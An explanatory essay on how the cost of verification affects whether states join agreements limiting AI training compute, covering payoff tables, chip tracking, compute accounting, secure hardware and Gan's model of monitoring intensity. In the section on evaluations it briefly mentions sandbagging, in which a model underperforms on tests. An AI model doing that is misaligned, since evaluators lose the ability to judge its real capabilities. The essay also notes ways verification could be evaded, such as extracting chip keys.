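# Verification costs and whether states join arms-control agreements

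## Why verification costs might keep states out of an agreement

Arms control is cooperation between rivals to limit weapons, or the means of making them, that each would otherwise build up against the other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) observe that states arm largely without agreed limits, and they put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2 percent of its total output. They find the rarity of arms control as puzzling as war, because two states could negotiate the same settlement that an arms race would leave them with and save the money they would have spent on arms.

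Verification costs might keep a state out of an arms-control agreement if enough checking to make the agreement trustworthy costs the state more than the agreement is worth to it. Inspectors, instruments and idle machinery all cost money, and if a state stays out because of that expense, both sides lose an agreement they wanted. The usual explanation for staying out is instead that each side fears the other will sign, build in secret and exploit the lead. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that intends to comply can prove it by letting its rival inspect. Something must make inspection unattractive, and its cost is one possible reason.

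In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect research and development to improve the prospects for agreements on artificial intelligence by lowering the costs of verification and the security worries that come with it. They cite the end of the Cold War as a precedent, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic deals and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

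The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also promised a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, which are weaker than arms control. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding did not appear in any written statement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge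 of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Joining, obeying and checking

Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement. A government that ratifies a cap on AI training participates, even if its laboratories later exceed it. Compliance means obeying the limits after joining. The same government complies if nobody under its authority trains a model above the cap. Verification means collecting and assessing evidence on whether a party complies, as when inspectors compare a data centre's power consumption with its training records.

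Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification techniques, such as satellite imagery and espionage, which don't need the inspected state's permission, from cooperative techniques, in which that state actively helps to demonstrate its own good conduct. Satellites can show that a rival has built a large data centre but not what its computers are calculating, so verifying a limit on computation depends heavily on cooperation. A state that joins such an agreement must accept inspection, so it has to weigh the cost of verification when deciding whether to join.

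In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, an equilibrium is a set of choices from which no state gains by changing its own choice alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explains this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Sitting together at either shop is an equilibrium, because neither friend gains by leaving alone. A situation can have several equilibria, and some can be bad for everybody.

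A mixed strategy is a choice between actions with set probabilities. An inspectorate uses a mixed strategy if it gives every declared data centre a one-in-five chance of a visit each month. A schedule that only looks random works equally well if the inspected state cannot see the reasons behind the visits.

### Why limit training compute

An enforceable limit needs something to count. For AI, the leading candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), that chips perform to train a model. A treaty could forbid any training run above a set number of FLOP.

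Developers need chips, data and algorithms to make an AI system, but only the chips are physical objects. Harack and colleagues argue that this makes compute easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms. Specialised chips also outperform other hardware by so much that developers can hardly do without them.

Limiting compute also makes an agreement easier to verify. Nobody has a settled way to classify future AI development as dangerous or safe, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats large training runs as a rough proxy for danger. Inspectors then need to determine only whether a known set of computers is carrying out a large training run, which is difficult but possible. Because the limit is a number, the parties can adjust it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines them raising the ceiling in steps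 as conditions improve, until it is so high that there is effectively no agreement.

Computation is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Finke notes that AI would keep improving under a fixed ceiling on computation, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same amount. Harack and colleagues also plan for the possibility that algorithms advance quickly, and that developers learn to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case inspectors would have to monitor the small sites too. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, including building and installing special verification hardware. The cost of verification therefore depends partly on how much governments invest beforehand.

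### Four outcomes for one state

Suppose two states have agreed to stop advancing their most capable AI systems, and nobody checks. Each can hold back as agreed or secretly advance, so each state faces four possible outcomes. Gan (2026) assigns illustrative numbers to these outcomes in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A state gets 1 point for surviving and 4 more for full strategic control over what follows, and the two states are assumed to split control equally if they make the same choice. A catastrophe wipes out all of these points. Its probability is 10 percent if both hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 points, and holding back subtracts 0.2.

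- **Mutual restraint.** The state survives with probability 0.9 and has half the control: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- **Successful breakout.** The state violates the limit in secret, and the violation succeeds before its rival can respond: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- **Open race.** Both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
- **Restraint while the rival advances.** The state survives without any control: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

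| Payoff to one state | Rival keeps to the limit | Rival exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps to the limit** | 2.5 (mutual restraint) | 0.6 (restraint while the rival advances) |
| **State exceeds the limit** | 3.2 (successful breakout) | 1.0 (open race) |

In the table, a state gets 3.2 by cheating and 2.5 by obeying if its rival obeys, and 1.0 by cheating and 0.6 by obeying if its rival cheats. Cheating is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is the open race, in which each state gets 1.0, even though each would get 2.5 if both obeyed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A treaty without verification doesn't change the payoffs, so both states could sign it, cheat, and end up where they would have been without it.

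Inspection makes a breakout likely to fail, but its cost reduces the gains from joining. Suppose inspection strict enough to make cheating unprofitable costs each state 1.8 on the same scale. A member then keeps 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7. Its outside payoff, meaning what it gets if it does not join, is the 1.0 of the open race, so it refuses. If a new method cuts the cost to 0.9, membership is worth 1.6 and the state joins. The highest cost it would accept is 1.5, the difference between mutual restraint and the race.

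Gan offers these values as illustrations, and no evidence establishes how much weight a government gives to survival or control. The order of the values matters more than their size, and theorists disagree about the order. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. A forum essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, accepts the label for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI.

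In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant domain. The result depends largely on how bad each state thinks losing control of such a system would be. If both think it would be bad enough, they pause without any need for deterrence. If they think it would be mild and they are close in capability, both race. The model also produces cases where only the state that is behind races, and cases where each state would gladly pause if it could be sure that the other would.

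Lowering the breakout payoff in the table from 3.2 to 2.0, with the other payoffs unchanged, reproduces that last case. Each state now does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual restraint and the open race are both equilibria. Since neither state wants to cheat an honest partner, verification would serve to reassure them, which may require much less verification.

### The argument in five premises

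The case for investing in cheaper verification, as a way to bring more states into agreements, rests on five premises.

1. Each state prefers mutual restraint to an open race. This is false of a government that expects to win the race and values winning above the risks that restraint would remove.
2. Some affordable amount of checking deters cheating. No such amount exists if a breakout succeeds faster than anyone could respond to its discovery.
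3. The cost of checking is what keeps at least one state out. The premise fails if that state would turn down inspections that cost it nothing.
4. Cutting the cost leaves the other payoffs unchanged. It would not do so if, for example, the same investment also made a breakout more rewarding.
5. Each state expects the other to join. A state that expects its rival to stay out may prefer to stay out as well, however cheap the inspections are.

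In these premises, "cost" means resource cost, which is the money, staff, equipment and lost computing time that verification uses up. It does not include security cost, which is the harm a state suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. An investment can lower one of these costs without affecting the other.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows almost by arithmetic. Each state gains more from restraint than from racing, but adequate verification uses up part of that gain. For at least one state it uses up the whole gain, so that state refuses to join. A cheaper method would leave that state some of the gain, and it would join because it expects its rival to join too.

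Real governments give some reason to doubt the premises. Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he is reluctant because he prefers to race, the first premise may not hold for one of the two states that matter most. Coe and Vaynman would dispute the third premise because they consider the cost of monitoring negligible compared with the cost of arming, and think the obstacle is the secrets that monitoring exposes. Vaynman's later book, which New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises, finds that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can create openings for arms control.

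States may also join an agreement while verification remains expensive. Finke attributes the acceptance of international inspections under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) to a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. Without that belief, governments might have found the inspections too expensive or too intrusive. In the table, such a belief lowers the payoff of the open race, so a state will accept more expensive or intrusive inspections to avoid it. A rise in membership after a technical advance is therefore weak evidence for the argument unless members' fears stayed about the same.

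### Joining, complying and lasting

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The International Atomic Energy Agency found it in breach of its obligations in 1993, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Joining an agreement, obeying it and staying in it are separate steps, and lower verification costs could affect any one of them without affecting the others.

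If every state that matters has already signed, better inspections may reduce cheating without adding members. Cheaper monitoring may also make an agreement last longer without changing who joins at the start. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which two states will support a pause from about month 19 to about month 32, but both would have joined at the original cost. Doubling the cost does change who joins, because the pause never begins.

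Some writers don't separate the effect on joining an agreement from the effect on staying in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, defines cooperation as both joining an agreement and continuing to participate in it. The definition suits the paper's subject, whether agreements on AI would be stable, but a finding that verification encourages cooperation in this sense doesn't show whether verification persuaded states to join or to stay.

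Stricter inspection deters more cheating, but if it costs more, it may keep out states that would have joined a laxer agreement. Exit clauses involve a similar trade-off. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out before they sign, especially in a field where their estimate of the risks may change quickly, and he recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice. An easy exit makes joining less risky but also makes it easier for the agreement to end early.

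## What it costs to verify a limit on AI training

A real government would face several inspection costs, rather than the single one in the example built on Gan's payoffs. There is no accepted estimate of how much money it would take to verify a limit on training compute. Researchers have mostly estimated how long each method would take to develop, and the few prices they give are for research equipment.

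### Five kinds of cost

States can shift resource costs between them more easily than any other kind of verification cost. Unless a treaty says otherwise, the inspecting state pays for its inspectors and analysts, while the inspected state pays for escorts, device installation and lost computing time. RAND, in *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, advises states to consider paying part of a rival's costs through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms, reasoning that whichever rival finds transparency more burdensome determines whether mutual restraint is feasible.

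States bear some of the resource cost at home. A government can't prove to a rival what its companies' chips are doing unless it knows this itself, so RAND counts chip registries, licensing and facility audits as part of a state's security. Neither the United States nor China has finished this work. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. They add that China divides oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body.

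Inspection creates a security risk for the inspected state, and money can't easily make up for it. An inspector who looks closely enough at a training run to measure it might also learn the developer's methods or copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. If an intelligence agency uses the same computers, its work is exposed too.

Verification can also disrupt computing that the agreement allows, and the inspected state and its companies bear the loss. Lost computing time counts towards resource cost, but a rule against fast connections between chips could make a permitted, medium-sized training run impractical even with every chip still running. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably need to carry out large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. An agreement meant to slow some dangerous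 research might then stop much other work too.

After a false alarm, the inspected state has to disprove a violation that never happened, and the inspecting state may abandon an agreement that its rival was obeying. In 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how the United States asked for seven on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev proposed three. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. On-site inspections would have settled some false alarms, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage.

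The last burden is delay, the time between a violation and a finding that a government can act on. It falls on the inspecting state, whose rival gains ground in the meantime. If a finding takes three months but a response would be effective only within two, the method deters nobody, however little it costs. RAND expects verification to lose force as states come to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is close, because less time then remains to punish a cheat.

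### Levels of access

These costs depend largely on verification access, meaning what inspectors may see, where, how often and with which instruments. The least intrusive arrangement is for each side to report on itself. The European Union, the United States and China already have some self-reporting requirements for AI developers, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which concludes that such reports do not replace outside checks.

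Unilateral methods include satellites, infrared sensors, intercepted communications, informants and records of chip sales. The Institute for Progress wants American intelligence agencies to use all of these to find large stocks of computing power abroad. It argues that technical verification works only if each side is confident that the other has no large undeclared data centres.

Cooperative access can be remote, with chips that report their own location. It becomes more intrusive when inspectors enter a building to count chips and install cameras, or put meters on the power lines and network cables. A device beside each chip can go further and compare the chip's memory with the program the operator declared. The most intrusive access is to the code, training data and weights. Inspectors can also interview staff or rely on whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International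 Agreements About AI Development*, expect both methods to be effective and note that they have strong precedent.

Scher and Thiergart also emphasise that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Two governments in a hurry could therefore start with intrusive inspections and accept the security risk. If they had several years to prepare, they could fund research instead and reveal less.

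### Locating the chips

Inspectors can apply a limit on training only to computers they know about. The simplest way to locate the chips is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart judge that this could begin immediately if the host lets inspectors in.

Chips could instead report where they are. A server sends the chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a private key, a secret number that identifies it. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives two milliseconds after the question was sent must come from within about 300 kilometres of the server. Using several servers around the world narrows down the location. A chip can seem farther away by answering late, but it can't seem closer. The method fails if someone extracts the key, because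 another computer near the servers can then answer in the chip's place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's work, notes that current chip security isn't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting it.

Location reports reveal much less than a visit, perhaps only the general area where a chip operates. They might also be ready fairly soon, at least for commercial purposes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all these checks are feasible in about a year. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald think these methods could also help monitor international agreements. But an agreement would have to cover more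 than exports, because China would want to know about chips that stay in the United States, and the United States would want to know about chips that China makes for itself.

Both methods require an accurate first count, and both fail if smugglers can move chips undetected. The International Atomic Energy Agency has the same difficulty with nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the agency combines accounts of declared material with inspections, cameras, satellite images and environmental sampling. A chip registry would resemble the accounts, but environmental sampling would not find undeclared chips because they leave no residue.

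Scher and Thiergart nevertheless prefer tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small data centres can work together as one. The treaty proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would also track chips to enforce its limits on training. There is no accepted figure for the cost of counting chips worldwide or putting a reporting device in every chip.

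### Showing that known chips are not training a large model

Inspectors can't tell what a chip is computing just from its location. Most chips that can run a finished AI model (inference) can also train a new one. Inspectors could start by excluding sites with equipment too weak for training, but Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips might be able to carry out a large training run together.

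For the remaining sites, they propose compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of everything its chips do, inspectors check the registry, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in total over 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of its chip-hours, the unexplained 5 percent amounts to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under a cap of 10²⁵ operations, the site would need almost eight months to break the limit using only its unexplained chip-hours. Eight such sites working together could do it in one month, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all sites.

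Inspectors can check the registry by re-running the programs in a random sample of entries and seeing whether the results match. If a developer hides a forbidden run behind 100 false entries and inspectors re-run each entry with a probability of 2 percent, the chance that they catch at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false entry.

For the data centre with 10,000 chips, re-running 2 percent of the work would take about 200 chips, or 25 servers with eight chips each. The Institute for Progress says that an advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $400,000 each, the 25 servers would cost $10 million, compared with $500 million for the servers in the data centre itself. This leaves out the building, electricity, staff and protection against spies, but it suggests that computing time is not the main obstacle to accepting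 re-running. The developer also has to hand over its program and data, and Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to build a computing facility that both sides would trust with that material.

Re-running can also produce false alarms. If the operators submit 10,000 entries, inspectors re-run about 200 of them. If harmless differences between machines cause a mismatch in one comparison in a hundred, honest operators would face about two false accusations. Inspectors could tolerate small mismatches, but a cheating operator might then find a way to hide violations within that tolerance.

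Inspectors would need less information from the operator if they could recognise training from outside, by its power consumption or network traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise its activity. It becomes more promising if the operator briefly shows inspectors its code, because they can then record what each kind of lawful work looks like and monitor more accurately from outside afterwards. The inspected state would take the security risk of showing its code only once, unless its programs changed.

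Scher and Thiergart see particular promise in limiting the connections between chips. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a finished model answering questions needs to send little more than text in and out of its group of chips. Engineers could therefore link 128 chips at high speed and give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users efficiently but would be of little use in a large training run. Existing equipment would probably need only minor changes. Inspectors would have to enter the building and monitor the cables, but they would not have to see any code. The risk to security is low, but the limit would also hinder lawful training that needs more than 128 chips.

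A more ambitious design puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared program without showing their contents to an inspector, and control which other chips the chip may contact. An enclosure protects the processor by destroying the chip if it detects tampering, so a false alarm could cost the owner an expensive chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The two years would start only once the work was funded. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress found that most of the promising verification technologies had still not become working prototypes.

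Some pilots of verification equipment have begun. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system to re-run computations on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, with devices that copy network traffic for checking. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Because Amodo builds such equipment, its confidence in the field is less informative than the failures the team reports.

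Chips that could only run finished models would remove much of the verification problem. MIRI reports a growing market since 2024 for chips specialised in inference, which would probably be inefficient for large-scale training, if they could do it at all. A determined government might still train models on them, so an agreement would need chips deliberately designed to make training impossible.

### Testing the right model

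Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, so states may also want to evaluate each other's models, for example by testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The inspecting state has to be sure that its rival hasn't submitted a weaker model for testing, while the rival wants to keep its model's weights secret. The inspecting state may also want to hide its test questions so that the developer can't train the model to pass the tests.

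A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. It could keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret. The processor would confirm that the model being tested has the same code and weights as the one in use, then release only the results. NVIDIA already sells a version under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart expect minimal versions of the method to be available soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

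Better chips would not improve the tests. MIRI considers the science of evaluation immature and finds that AI capabilities in 2026 still outpace evaluators' ability to measure them. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, as an open problem. The correct model could therefore pass its tests on a perfectly secure processor and still be dangerous. There is no accepted estimate of the cost of a programme of authenticated evaluations.

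### The Oxford proposal

Harack and colleagues designed their scheme for an especially difficult case. They assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. Under the scheme, engineers install narrow-purpose verification hardware in each country's data centres, and the states create a separate, mutually verified data centre whose equipment and software both sides have examined.

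A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anybody alters the data behind it, could link the two parts. The device in an ordinary data centre records fingerprints of what the chips process, while the contents stay with the operator. When inspectors select a piece of work, the operator sends the encrypted program and data to the shared centre. The centre checks them against the fingerprint, reruns the program and reports only whether the work matches its declaration. An article in Lawfare describes the general principle, in which one party runs agreed code on its private data and proves that the result is valid, while the other party sees only the result.

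The scheme is meant mainly to lower security cost, since inspectors learn whether an operator obeyed the rules without learning its methods. Harack and colleagues also expect controls on chips to be precise enough to keep disruption to other computing small. MIRI points out that a narrow-purpose monitoring device does less than the AI chip beside it, so it may be easier to manufacture, and inspectors can check it more thoroughly for hidden functions.

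Resource cost would rise at first, because the states would have to develop the devices, install them in small data centres as well as large ones, and build the shared centre. Harack and colleagues call the necessary investments major. The shared centre would also be an attractive target, since a hidden flaw in it could give one state the other's most valuable programs. Harack and colleagues consider putting it on neutral ground, which would prevent either state from controlling the site but would not prove that the equipment had no hidden flaws. The centre could not check chips that a government kept secret, so the states would still have to search for undeclared computers.

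States can reduce some verification costs without new technology. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An inspector who visits a data centre beside a missile laboratory may also learn about the laboratory, and moving the data centre removes that part of the security cost.

### Who might pay for better methods

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work out together what verification both sides could accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) propose turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They regard oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require further research, testing and discussions with public authorities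 and industry. They also want research that both sides can trust, which matters because a government may distrust a device designed only by its rival's engineers.

The Institute for Progress made the most detailed funding proposal of 2026 for this field, which employs barely 50 people worldwide by some optimistic counts. It wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to lead a consortium with industry that would fund prototypes and build hardware for testing them. A rack of the most advanced equipment can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The proposal also includes a pilot data centre where inspectors could verify all the work, so engineers can learn whether the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

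In one of the proposed competitions, teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. They could win prizes for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would produce evidence on false alarms and missed violations that a laboratory demonstration with cooperative operators cannot supply.

The Institute for Progress sets no overall budget for the consortium. It asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but that sum covers everything the centre does. Lee and Hedlin put the centre's current budget at $15 million and the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, at nearly $90 million. The Institute for Progress also wants verification programmes at the National Science Foundation and at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, whose predecessor paid for research on detecting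 Soviet nuclear tests.

Philanthropic offers have been smaller. Longview Philanthropy offered between $2 million and $10 million in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* for work such as location verification, tamper-proof enclosures and attempts to break existing security. The funding described in *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* is for designs that engineers could deploy within one to five years, with a preference for software updates and additions to existing chips over new chip designs. Retrofitting avoids the years needed to design new chips and replace old ones.

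Private customers might eventually pay for some of the equipment. According to the Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, data centre companies could use it to prove that nobody had altered or sabotaged a customer's work. But in its 2026 proposal, the institute judges the technology too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone.

Nobody has measured how much any of these investments would save, so the entries below follow from how each method works.

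| Investment | Cost it lowers | Costs it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | Delay in finding undeclared data centres | Security cost of checking what known chips calculate |
| Chips that report their location | Resource cost of repeated visits; security cost of letting inspectors in to count chips | All costs of checking what the chips calculate |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Security cost, because inspectors need no code | Disturbance to lawful training; resource cost of watching the cables |
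| Secure processors beside AI chips | Security cost of examining a chip's work; delay before a finding | Resource cost of fitting them; false alarms from tamper sensors |
| Mutually verified data centre | Security cost of re-running programs | Resource cost of building it and repeating the work; delay in finding undeclared chips |
| Trusted execution environments for evaluations | Security cost of testing a rival's model | False alarms and missed dangers that result from poor tests |
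| Test clusters and cheating competitions | False alarms; resource cost of installing methods that don't work | Security cost of whatever access inspectors still need |

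## When two states will pay to be verified

Cheaper inspection brings a state into an agreement only if the state can then afford enough of it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint of November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much inspection two rivals need and how much of it they would pay for. The payoffs are the four from the earlier example: 2.5 points for mutual restraint (C), 3.2 for a successful breakout (T), 1.0 for the open race (R) and 0.6 for restraint while the rival advances (S). The earlier example assumed a cost for adequate inspection, but Gan derives it from how tempting cheating is and how long the other state has to respond.

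The payoffs are illustrative, so the results can't forecast the cost of a real treaty, but they show how the conditions for an agreement relate to each other. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, but the two central conditions take only a few lines and are easy to check by hand.

### The order of moves

One state leads in AI, and the other is six months behind. At a public review date, they make one round of decisions about whether to pause.

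1. The leader proposes a monitoring intensity, written m. This is the rate at which verification would uncover a violation if one were under way. At an intensity of 0.05 findings per month, inspectors would need 20 months on average to find a continuing violation.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both states race and get 1.0 each.
3. If the follower accepts, each state immediately pays η × m, where η (eta) is the cost per unit of intensity. Gan sets η at 27, so raising the intensity by 0.01 findings per month costs each state 0.27 points.
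4. Each state chooses whether to pause or secretly advance, without seeing the other's choice. A state that advances cannot stop again before the round ends.
5. If only one state advances, inspectors may find out. Their findings are public and always true. A finding helps only if it arrives within the response window, written w, which is the time in which the other state can still answer effectively.
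6. After a timely finding, the state that obeyed either restarts its own development or keeps waiting. If it restarts, both states get the race payoff of 1.0. If it waits, the cheat gets 3.2 and the waiting state 0.6, just as if nobody had found anything.

The state that obeyed will restart, because a payoff of 1.0 is better than 0.6. Its threat to restart is therefore credible, though it would not be with every set of payoffs. Both states pay for monitoring before they choose whether to cheat, so the payment affects only whether they join, not whether they cheat.

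Gan's game includes the response to a violation, whereas *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection.

### How much monitoring deters cheating

Suppose the rival obeys. Findings arrive at a constant average rate, so the chance that a cheat escapes detection for the whole response window is e^(−mw). With that probability the cheat gets T, and otherwise it gets R. By obeying it would get C. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

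e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

Subtracting R from both sides and dividing by T − R gives e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R). Taking logarithms turns this into a minimum intensity:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

The quantity ξ (xi) measures the temptation to break out. It is the natural log of the ratio of two gains, both relative to an arms race: the gain from cheating successfully, 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, and the gain from mutual restraint, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. If the response window is 12 months, deterring a breakout requires at least 0.383/12 = 0.0319 findings per month.

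That is not much monitoring. Inspectors would take about 31 months on average to find a violation, and they would have only a 32 percent chance of finding it within the 12 months that count. This monitoring is enough because a state that cheats has more to lose than to gain. Compared with obeying, it gets 0.7 points more if it escapes detection and 1.5 points less if inspectors catch it in time. Its expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as it would get by obeying.

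A government might still reject a system that would miss two out of three violations. It may doubt that its rival weighs the outcomes as Gan assumes, and want a breakout to be unlikely to succeed even if the rival attempts one. To keep the chance of success at or below β, the intensity must be at least ln(1/β)/w. For a 10 percent chance and a 12-month window, that is 0.192 findings per month, six times what deterrence requires. At Gan's cost of 27, this intensity would take 5.2 points from each state, more than three times what either gains from mutual restraint. A government that insists on near-certain detection may therefore rule out an agreement that much weaker monitoring could sustain.

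### How much monitoring the states will buy

A state joins if mutual restraint, after paying for monitoring, is at least as good as the race: C − ηm ≥ R. The most monitoring it will accept is therefore

m ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η at 27, this limit is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings per month for both states, since they are alike in this respect. If they differed, the agreement would have to stay within the lower limit and still provide enough monitoring to deter the state that was harder to deter.

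An agreement is possible because the lowest monitoring intensity that deters cheating, 0.0319, is below the highest that both states will accept, 0.0556. Both prefer the minimum, since more monitoring would cost them more without changing what either does. At that level, each state pays 0.86 points and keeps 1.64, compared with 1.0 in the race. However, a state at exactly the minimum is indifferent between obeying and cheating, so cautious negotiators would choose a slightly higher intensity.

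Even if the states spent their entire gain on monitoring, they could not afford to catch most violations. At that level of spending, the monitoring intensity would be 0.0556 findings per month, which gives inspectors a 49 percent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months.

### The highest cost both states will accept

The two limits leave room for an agreement if ξ/w is no greater than (C − R)/η. Rearranging this gives the highest cost per unit of monitoring at which both states will join:

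η ≤ (C − R) × w/ξ.

The threshold is 1.5 × 12/0.383, or about 47, for a 12-month response window, and 22.5 for a 5.74-month window. The table shows what happens when the cost starts at 54 and engineers halve it twice. The states' payments and payoffs are for the start of a planned 36-month pause, when the window is 12 months.

| Cost per unit (η) | Each state's payment | Payoff from joining | Do both join? | Last month in which both support the pause |
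|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 1.72 | 0.78 | No | Never begins |
| 27 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes | 18.9 |
| 13.5 | 0.43 | 2.07 | Yes | 31.8 |

Cutting the cost from 54 to 27 makes an agreement possible because it brings the cost below the threshold of 47. Halving it again, to 13.5, adds no members, but it saves each state 0.43 points at the start and lengthens the pause. A larger cut doesn't necessarily increase participation more. An 11 percent cut from 54 to 48 leaves both states outside, but a further cut of only 4 percent, to 46, brings both in.

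Gan treats each review date as a new decision about whether to accept the agreement, so the same condition determines whether the states begin a pause and whether they would still support it later. At a cost of 27, they stop supporting it after month 18.9 because the response window has become too short. At a cost of 13.5, Gan's game stops applying after month 31.8, when only 4.2 months of the pause remain. The follower would need that long to catch up in secret, so a breakout that began later could not succeed before the leader restarted on schedule. The states could still afford monitoring at that point, and any cost up to about 16 would give the same date.

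### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's model, a pause stops the states from developing more capable AI but not from acquiring chips. They keep using their growing stock to serve customers and do safety research, but a state that decides to cheat can switch those chips to training.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times as much computation only doubles its speed. After 24 months, a state has 16 times as much computation as at the start and can do its own research four times as fast. The leader's best model has not changed in the meantime, so a secret programme catches up with it sooner.

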